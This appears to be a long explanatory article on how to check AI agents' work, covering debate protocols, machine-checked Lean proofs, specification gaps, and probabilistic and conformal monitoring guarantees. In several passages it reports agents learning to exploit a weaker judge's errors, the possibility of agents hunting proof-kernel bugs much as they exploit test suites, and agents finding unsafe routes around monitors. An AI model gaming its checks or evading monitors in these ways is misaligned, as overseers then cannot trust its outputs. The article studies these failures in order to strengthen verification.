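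To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it introduces, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

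When no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. Instability therefore reduces coverage but doesn't help a dishonest prover.

The computation and number of debates required still limit how far the method extends. The computation the estimator needs grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and 11 billion for ten. The advantage of honesty also shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds d, so getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or about 1,000 if ρ is 4 and there are five rounds.

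The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the judge is right about any particular one. If training reaches the theorem's equilibrium, the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But with ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem allows each of its two conditions to fail on only about two questions in a million.

An earlier version of this proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later became co-authors. The main theorem from 2023 on uncertain judgments also exists in a form that a computer can check.

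### Does debate make weaker judges more accurate?

The theorems assume that an honest debater plays well and that the judge decides a narrow question correctly. Experiments test debate with real models and people, and most compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table shows the change in macro-F1, the mean of the judge's F1 scores for identifying correct and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

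| Debaters and judge | Task | Change from consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (within noise) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within noise) | 67% | 53% |

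Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. The two judges that did not benefit often just summarised what the critic had written. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the false-negative rate. With a 50% base success rate and a 10% false-negative rate, lowering a judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 21% would raise precision from 75% to 81%. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A company could therefore get most of the gain by asking a capable critic for one objection and having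 the judge check it.

Results for human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

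The human result is less certain than it first appears. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so a 95% interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. Confidence helped identify better judgments. In the pooled debate and deliberation groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of people were that confident.

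Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. When the researchers had not planted a belief in the judge's prompt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven brought no significant gain. The results may differ from Elasky's because Elasky's critic could agree with a correct answer. This experiment required one debater to defend a false answer, which does little to help a judge that already knows the correct one.

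Persuasion can also mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), when one debater used an argument that exploited a bias, human judges sided with that debater in 62% of 196 written responses.

Debate may be more useful for training than for judging finished work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors when there was no critic, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when there was one. The critic needed constraints, because otherwise it could also learn to fool the judge.

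### Which agent work fits

The theorems fit work that an agent can record as a series of steps, where a person could judge each step from a few earlier entries. Screening studies for a review, reconciling accounts and extracting figures from documents all have this form. If a revenue figure comes from a draft instead of the final report, a critic can point to that entry, and the judge needs only the two documents to check the claim.

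Debate partly suits software. A critic that has found a bug can show an input on which the program fails, and the judge can run the program on that input. The claim that a program has no bugs is harder to check, because it resembles the claim that a number has no factors. Both debaters may be confident that a program of 100,000 lines contains a bug without being able to find it. Under the prover-estimator protocol, the estimator could then assign low probabilities that the program's parts are correct, and the agent would have to supply enough tests to make its claim stable.

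Debate about single steps works poorly when quality depends on the whole result, as with a program's overall design or a business strategy. It can also miss a requirement that the instructions left out, since no step in the record corresponds to it. The experiments don't show how well debate works on long records, because their tasks were short questions and self-contained problems.

A developer can make more work suitable for short checks by requiring the agent to record which sources and earlier results it used for each step. Without this record, a judge who wants to check one step may have to read the entire run.

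## Machine-checked proofs and the gap between specification and intent

A developer can ask an agent for a record so detailed that a program can check every step without judgment. Software for writing and checking such records is called a *proof assistant*, and Lean is a widely used example. The confidence ceiling on resampling does not apply to a proof checker, just as it does not apply to a perfect test suite. A proof checker can also find a faulty step without the opponent that a debate requires.

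### How Lean accepts a proof

A theorem in Lean is a statement in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes it. Suppose a proof has already established that every number divisible by 4 is even and that 12 is divisible by 4. It can then apply the first fact to the second to conclude that 12 is even. The kernel accepts this step after confirming that the second fact exactly matches the condition in the first, with 12 as the number. Every Lean proof reduces to small steps like this. An agent may find them by trial and error, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

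If the kernel works correctly, it produces no false positives relative to the stated theorem, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, however long. A judge that misses one invalid step in a thousand becomes less trustworthy as proofs grow, whereas extra length only adds to a kernel's checking time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in about 13 million lines of code, and that experts concluded the formalisation had worked.

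The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, and if only some of them accept a proof, at least one has a fault. In July 2026 the developers fixed two bugs that could have let a malicious project prove any statement, including false ones. Lean's release notes credit Patrick Hulin with finding one, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. They also describe a false proof that a researcher built to exploit both the other bug and a separate one in an external checker, so it could have passed both Lean and that checker.

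The developers say in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that they fixed the second bug an hour after it was reported. The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's underlying theory, and an ordinary proof could not trigger it. But an agent rewarded for passing the kernel could learn to look for such bugs, just as agents learn to exploit test suites. A buyer should therefore recheck important proofs outside the agent's control, using an updated kernel and a second checker.

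The buyer also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or add an unproved statement as an axiom. A program can find both by tracing the theorem's dependencies.

### Why Rice's theorem does not forbid this

Rice's theorem (1953) seems to rule out automatic verification of software. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it sorts lists correctly. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

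No procedure can always decide whether a program sorts correctly, because it could then be used to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To test whether a program P finishes, one would write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting.

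A proof checker has an easier task because it receives a proof along with the program and can reject the program if the proof is missing or invalid. This avoids false positives but produces false negatives, since some correct programs will fail the check. The producer can reduce the false negatives by writing the program to be easier to prove correct.

The producer has to do the hard work of finding a proof and may not succeed. The extra time needed can be modest when the producer is a capable AI model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed Navier–Stokes solution in September, then 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

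### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some results without a Lean formalisation could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation, which would be about 156 of the 372.

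The difference between the two groups matters because the pool of problems is so large. Suppose a model submits a proof for each of 4,000 problems and 300 are right. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 185 wrong proofs, so only 62% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A working proof checker would reject every wrong proof, no matter how many the model submitted.

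A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and only clarifying assumptions or updating a citation in the rest. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had thoroughly examined the remaining manuscripts in a day.

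What a reader can rely on depends on how much of the result Lean has checked.

| Status of the result | What the reader may rely on | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Full Lean proof, stated with standard library definitions | The Lean theorem is proved | Whether a short statement matches the claim |
| Full Lean proof, stated with new definitions | The Lean theorem is proved | The statement and every definition behind it |
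| Lean proof of some parts | Those parts are proved | The rest of the argument and how the parts fit together |
| No Lean proof | The manuscript is a candidate proof | Every step, and every unconfirmed result it uses |
| Withdrawn | Nothing about the claimed result | Whether a repair is possible |

The result on the Riemann zeta function belongs in the first row. Its zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the 199-page manuscript claims to exclude zeros from a region where nobody had ruled them out before. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the Lean statement has only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library. A specialist can compare those nine lines with the claim and let the kernel check the proof. They also link to a check of the Lean proof by someone outside OpenAI.

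Some formalisations cover only part of a family of manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, records Lean work on only four of the nine manuscripts in one family and labels that work "engineering lemmas". For another family, the survey's initial record shows a formal statement only for a symmetric special case. OpenAI had supplied further Lean files for the general result, but the survey did not build them.

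Results can also depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page argument that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the argument uses two other new, unconfirmed results from the release. If a Lean proof took those results as assumptions, the kernel would certify only that the conclusion follows from them.

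### What outsiders have checked

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* has since marked the Lean statements of several families as faithful. Its reviewers did not build or fully check the Lean proofs, so a reader also needs the result of rerunning a kernel, which checks only the proofs.

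Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formalisation, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, considered seven relevant and found only one verified in Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts with errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

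Expert review is slower and less certain than rerunning a proof checker's kernel. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof attempt that seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it. Published human mathematics also contains errors. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

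### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. The statement may be weaker than the intended one or apply to nothing. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a theorem because there are no such primes.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a check for this problem. One AI model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, and another compared the translation with the original conjecture. In an early draft covering 13 problems, the check exposed two faulty statements, which the researchers corrected. One omitted a change of scale, which would have made a condition impossible to satisfy, and the other omitted part of the conclusion. The check relies on an AI judge, so it can still miss errors, and the study does not give its error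 rates.

A developer can limit the damage from a model judge's errors by giving it only the question that requires judgment. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool in which a model assesses whether a Lean statement matches the paper it formalizes, while ordinary software determines whether the statement has a complete proof. The model may wrongly accept a statement as faithful, but it can't make an unproved statement count as proved.

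In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult theorem related to quantum computing, and people judged whether the code stated the intended theorem. The team and an author of the original mathematical paper read the main statement and traced its definitions down to Lean's basic concepts. They could leave the proof itself to the kernel, which saved a lot of labour. But if a team of readers got one statement in 20 wrong, only 95% of the kernel-approved theorems would be what the user had asked for, however sound the kernel was.

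### Specifications for software

The same methods apply to programs. A developer writes a formal specification, and the agent supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input. But a specification can easily omit something obvious.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items out of order. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

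output is in ascending order, and for every value x, count of x in output = count of x in input

A specification for sorting must require each value to appear the same number of times in the input and output lists. If it required only that the same values appear in both, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and lose a duplicate. Even with this requirement, the specification puts no limit on running time. It also allows the program to swap records with equal sorting keys, which would be a fault if the user had already arranged the records by date within each department.

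A developer can look for such omissions by testing the specification itself. It should accept correct outputs and reject deliberately wrong ones, such as an empty list or a list with a missing duplicate. These tests check the specification on a few examples, and the proof then shows that the program meets it on every input.

### What proofs protected in a compiler

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began developing in the 2000s, provided early evidence that such proofs have practical value. It translates source code into processor instructions, and it came with a machine-checked proof that this translation preserves the program's meaning.

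Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for differences. By 2011, they had reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover at the time, but in its verified middle stages they found none of the errors they had found in the middle stages of the other compilers. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had not found a program that the development version of CompCert at the time compiled incorrectly.

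One of the CompCert faults came from its formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that didn't exist, even though the proof was valid for the processor as described. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the fault did not silently produce a wrong result.

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), an essay shared on Hacker News by the user bumbledraven, describes a recent case of the same pattern. A data-compression library had been rewritten in Lean with proofs of correctness, but testing revealed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker disrupt the program, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ support code that compiled Lean programs run on.

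### How often agents can write verified code

In *vericoding*, an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, collects 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for proving Rust programs correct) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which may explain part of their higher success rates, but the tasks also differed between languages.

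These percentages measure the share of tasks solved, not the reliability of accepted solutions, since a sound checker rejects every failed attempt. They date from September 2025, before agents produced the huge formal proofs of 2026, so current models can probably do better.

Models have had more trouble writing the specifications. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues gave models 189 programming tasks described in words. The best model wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for only about half of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark that tests translation of instructions into a formal planning language. Most translations followed the rules of the language, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning, depending on the setting.

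If the same agent writes the specification and the proof, programs with weak specifications can pass verification more often than programs with correct ones, because weak specifications are easier to prove. Suppose half of an agent's specifications are correct and half are too weak, and the agent finds a proof for 60% of the correct ones and 90% of the weak ones. Only 40% of the accepted programs then have a proof that covers what the user wanted. Some of the others may still work, but their proofs don't establish this. For example, the agent may write a proper sorting program even when the specification would also allow a program that returns an empty list.

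A developer gets more from vericoding when the specification is much shorter than the program and comes from someone other than the agent. Sorting meets the first condition. So does speeding up an existing program, because the specification can simply require the same outputs as the original. It is much harder to state formally what makes a user interface clear or a market analysis persuasive.

### Why an agent's behaviour is harder to prove

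Unlike a finished program, which is a fixed text in a language with exact rules, an agent's behaviour is a series of actions that a neural network chooses as it runs, in an environment that people and other programs also change.

The number of possible runs and states grows very quickly. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps has 10^100 possible runs, and a system described by 300 yes-or-no facts can be in about 2 × 10^90 states. A proof can cover them all without checking each one by showing that every allowed action preserves a certain property, but this requires an exact rule for what each action does.

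Formal specifications often leave out part of the environment. Suppose a company proves that its agent can delete files only inside a project folder. If the folder contains a link to a shared archive, and the formal model doesn't include links, the agent may delete the archive even though the proof is valid. Websites and colleagues' replies are even harder to model.

Contracts between parts are a partial answer. Each part states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, a redaction tool guarantees that its output contains no customer names, and an email tool assumes it receives only redacted text and guarantees to send it only to approved addresses. If every assumption follows from another part's guarantee, without circular reasoning, the guarantees combine into a statement about the whole system. A system of ten parts, each with 1,000 states, has 10^30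 combined states, but a developer who checks the parts separately has only 10,000 to consider.

Nobody can currently prove a contract such as "the language model understands the request". But a developer can put a simple monitor between the model and its tools and prove the monitor correct. For example, the monitor can block every email to an unapproved address, whatever the model does, provided all email goes through it.

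A rule against unsafe actions prevents certain harms but doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes a single study of agents handling customer transactions, in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review also finds that current monitors provide guarantees only for single actions or short sequences, and it rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very uncertain.

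### Bounding the probability of a violation

Many policies depend on facts that a monitor can't establish with certainty, such as whether a message contains confidential information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., June 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that an action would violate a written policy.

The developer writes the policy as logical rules and gives the monitor a range of probabilities for each uncertain fact. Before each action, the monitor traces which earlier messages, files and tool results the action depends on. It then calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with those ranges, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

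In the paper's example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% probability that the first message refers to a confidential client and a 25% probability that the second does. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50% limit would allow the action, but the probability that at least one message refers to a confidential client could be as high as 70%.

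The method does not assume that errors are independent. The table shows the method applied to the two messages and to a made-up case in which text leaks only if two redaction tools, each with a 5% chance of failing, both fail.

| How the two events relate | At least one message is confidential | Both redaction tools fail |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as much as possible | 45% | 5% |
| They are independent | 59% | 0.25% |
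| They never coincide | 70% | 0% |

Without information about how the tools' errors are correlated, a sound monitor has to use the highest figure in each column, 70% and 5%. Assuming independence would understate by a factor of 20 the risk that both tools fail. If the developer knows how the errors relate, the monitor can use this to compute a tighter bound.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of uncertain facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts already have about a million combinations. The monitor therefore uses a faster approximation that tracks facts only individually and in pairs. This approximation can overestimate the highest possible risk but never underestimate it, so the monitor blocks some acceptable actions. In tests that included command-line agents, the monitor balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

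Long runs make the bound harder to meet. Suppose each outgoing message has at most a 0.2% chance of leaking a secret, and the company allows a total risk of 5% per run. Without information about how leaks are correlated across messages, the monitor can guarantee this limit for only 25 messages. To establish the 0.2% figure with 95% confidence, the company would need about 1,500 test cases with no failures.

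The guarantee covers only violations of the written policy, so an agent can comply with it and still do the task badly or cause a harm that the policy doesn't mention. The guarantee also holds only if the test cases represent the tool's actual use and an attacker can't influence when a tool fails. If an attacker learns to word a secret so that the classifier misses it, the measured failure rate and the bound no longer apply.

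## Statistical guarantees and the supply of checked examples

The monitor for outgoing messages needed about 1,500 labelled test cases to support its 0.2% figure. Other statistical guarantees also depend on labelled examples, meaning outputs that someone has compared with ground truth. A developer with enough of these examples can bound a verifier's error rate without knowing how the verifier works, if future work resembles the examples.

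### Turning a judge's scores into an alarm

*E-valuator*, by researchers at Genentech and MIT, starts with an AI judge that scores an agent's run after every step. A developer could stop a run as soon as the score looks bad, but checking repeatedly causes more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a successful run, they will flag 64% of successful runs at least once.

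The method avoids this by calculating, after each step, how much more likely the whole series of scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose the judge marks each step "doubtful" or "fine", and marks 60% of steps doubtful in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. If the marks are independent, each "doubtful" multiplies the ratio by 3 (60% divided by 20%), and each "fine" halves it (40% divided by 80%). Three doubtful steps in a row raise the ratio from 1 to 27.

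In a successful run, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next step equals its present value. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An alarm that sounds when the ratio reaches 20 therefore flags at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last.

This argument requires the exact ratio, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. *E-valuator* uses half of the labelled runs to train a simple statistical model for each step. These models estimate the ratio without assuming that the scores are independent. The developer then takes the successful runs from the other half, records the highest ratio that each one reached, and sets the alarm level near the top of that list. With 200 successful runs and a 5% limit, the alarm level is the fifth-highest value. Only four of the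 200 runs (2%) exceed it, which leaves a margin in case these runs happened to have unusually low ratios. With at least 95% probability, the alarm will flag no more than 5% of future successful runs.

A judge whose scores are accurate probabilities doesn't remove the need for this step. In an example from the paper, a judge accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. A developer who wants to lose at most 1% of successful runs might stop every run that scores below 1%, but this would lose about half of the successful runs because the low-scoring group is so large.

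The researchers tested the method with three agents on six collections of mathematics problems and general questions. They calibrated it on 20% of the runs and tested it on the rest, over 50 random splits. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit on all six collections. The judges were weak, scoring a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the collection. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs cut computing by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Most runs ended within a few steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about runs that last for hours.

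### What a limit on false alarms leaves open

*E-valuator* limits only false negatives, so a rule that never raises an alarm meets any such limit and accepts every wrong output. The table compares this rule with four others that *E-valuator* tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts, with the limit at 40%. The last two columns apply the odds formula, counting a run as accepted if it never triggers an alarm.

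| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged | Precision from a 50% base | Precision from a 20% base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Judge's score with a calibrated alarm level | 12% | 36% | 58% | 26% |
| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% | 76% | 44% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the gambler's rule | 41% | 84% | 79% | 48% |
| Judge's score without calibration | 60% | 84% | 71% | 38% |

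The first three rules stay within the limit, but their precision ranges from 50% to 76%, from a 50% base. The rule with the highest precision slightly exceeds the limit.

The paper notes that a developer can instead reverse the test to limit the share of failing runs that the alarm misses. This bounds the false-positive rate but not precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong outputs and 30% of correct ones, and the agent is right 10% of the time, precision is only 77%.

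### Setting a threshold for acceptance

A company that cares about precision can calibrate for it directly. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, gives a general procedure for choosing a setting, such as an acceptance threshold, that keeps an error rate below a target.

Suppose experts have checked 1,000 of an agent's outputs, and an AI judge has scored each one from 0 to 1. The company wants at most 5% of accepted outputs to be wrong. Before looking at the data, it writes down a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest. For each threshold in turn, it counts the accepted outputs and the wrong ones among them, and calculates a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. It stops at the first threshold where this limit exceeds 5% and uses the one before it. These made-up figures show how the procedure works:

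| Accept scores of at least | Outputs accepted | Wrong among them | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.85 | 420 | 13 | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.80 | 520 | 21 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.75 | 600 | 29 | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The company would set the threshold at 0.85 rather than 0.75. The measured error rate at 0.75 is below 5%, but that could be because this sample contained unusually few wrong outputs.

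The company makes a mistake only if it picks a threshold with a true error rate above 5%. It can pick one only if the earliest such threshold on its list passes the test, and an unrepresentative sample causes that at most 5% of the time. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is.

This risk is the δ in "with probability 1 − δ", which refers to the draw of the labelled examples. If 100 companies each drew their own 1,000 examples and followed the procedure, about 95 or more of them would have a true error rate of at most 5%. The rest would have a higher rate and no way of knowing it. The phrase doesn't mean that a particular accepted output is correct with probability 95%, and even a company whose true error rate is below 5% can see a higher rate in a given week.

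The procedure works with a poor judge, but it reduces coverage. In the example, the company accepts 42% of outputs. If 700 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, it rejects 293 of them. With a 1% target, no threshold in the table would pass, so the company would have to reject every output. The same could happen with the consulting and banking tasks on which ten runs of Claude Opus 4.8 were compared. If the company scored each claim by the number of runs that agreed on it, no threshold would meet a 5% target, because 34% of even the unanimous claims were wrong.

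### An error rate among all tasks or among accepted outputs

Conformal risk control, a related method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, limits an average loss. If the loss is 1 for each wrong output accepted and 0 otherwise, the developer picks the loosest threshold at which

(wrong outputs accepted + 1) / (labelled examples + 1) ≤ target.

The guarantee has no separate δ because it averages over the draw of the examples as well as over future tasks. The method requires a loss that never decreases as the threshold loosens. The number of wrong acceptances meets this condition, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not, because it can rise or fall.

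A "guaranteed 5% error rate" can mean that at most 5% of all tasks end in a wrong acceptance, or that at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong. A buyer should ask which. If the agent's judge accepts 10% of outputs and half of those are wrong, then 5% of all tasks end in a wrong acceptance. The agent meets the first guarantee, although its precision is only 50%.

*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone. It uses the stricter denominator, executed actions, and limits the harmful share of them to a level the user chooses. The limit still applies to actions rather than whole runs, so if one executed action in 1,000 is harmful and each run has 100 actions, up to 10% of runs could contain a harmful action.

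*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on complete runs instead. Its risk measure combines the risks from retrieving documents, calling tools and giving the final answer, so several moderate risks can add up to a large one. If a developer calibrates only on final answers, a run that went wrong earlier can pass because its answer looks acceptable.

### When the promise stops holding

These methods assume that the labelled examples and the future tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. *ToolChain-CRC* applies this assumption to whole runs, so the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. But the next run must come from the same mixture of tasks, the same agent and the same working environment as the calibration runs.

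Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average loss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. Suppose 90% of accepted outputs are routine repairs with a 1% error rate, and 10% are security changes with a 41% error rate. The overall error rate is 5%, which would meet a company's 5% target despite the high error rate on security changes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proposes a version for agents' tool calls that sets separate limits by role. Separate limits require labelled examples for each group.

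If security changes grow from 10% to 50% of the accepted outputs, the average error rate rises from 5% to 21%, even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed. Harder tasks can also reduce precision by lowering the base success rate.

A change of incentives is harder to allow for, because an agent that trains or searches against the judge produces more of the wrong outputs that the judge accepts. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses one version of this problem, in which an organisation keeps training a model after deploying it. The method keeps a running score for each possible threshold, like the gambler's money in *E-valuator*, and updates it as outcomes arrive. The model may release an output only at a threshold with enough accumulated evidence.

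Khosravi and Huo prove that the error rate among released outputs stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number released, so quadrupling the releases halves the margin. The proof assumes that the risk falls as the calibrated score rises. The method also requires feedback on whether outputs were right. This is easy to get for the models they consider, which train on automatically checkable rewards. For a market analysis or a program's design, somebody would have to keep labeling outputs as right or wrong.

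### The price in labels

Suppose a company wants to show that a verifier's false-positive rate is below 1%. It collects wrong outputs, runs the verifier on them and finds that it accepts none. If the true rate were 1% or more, the probability of this result with n independent wrong outputs would be at most 0.99^n. That falls below 5% at n = 299. In general:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − false-positive rate)

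*E-valuator* gives the same formula for the minimum number of successful runs needed to support its alarm. For low rates, this number is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

| Limit to show with 95% confidence | Wrong outputs needed if the verifier accepts none | Needed if it accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good verifier may still fail the test. One with an actual false-positive rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of accepting none of 299 wrong outputs. A company that wants a reasonable chance of confirming a good verifier needs a larger sample.

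Finding enough wrong outputs takes more review as the agent improves, because they become rarer. An agent that is right 90% of the time has to produce about 3,000 outputs before reviewers find 299 wrong ones. Checking only accepted outputs takes less work. If 299 of them are all correct, the company can say with 95% confidence that precision is above 99%. This figure describes the agent and verifier together on that mix of tasks, so it doesn't carry over to a new agent. If an expert needs eight hours to judge each output, checking 299 takes about 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year.

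The examples must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give 300 outputs, but if the verifier's verdicts on attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 outputs are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones. Finding no false positives among them would support an upper limit of about 5% on the false-positive rate, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent.

If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, even a verifier with perfect precision has only about a 0.2% chance of passing 299 reviews without an apparent mistake. Researchers often don't report how reliable their labels are. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. He selected the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole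 field.

### What testing cannot establish

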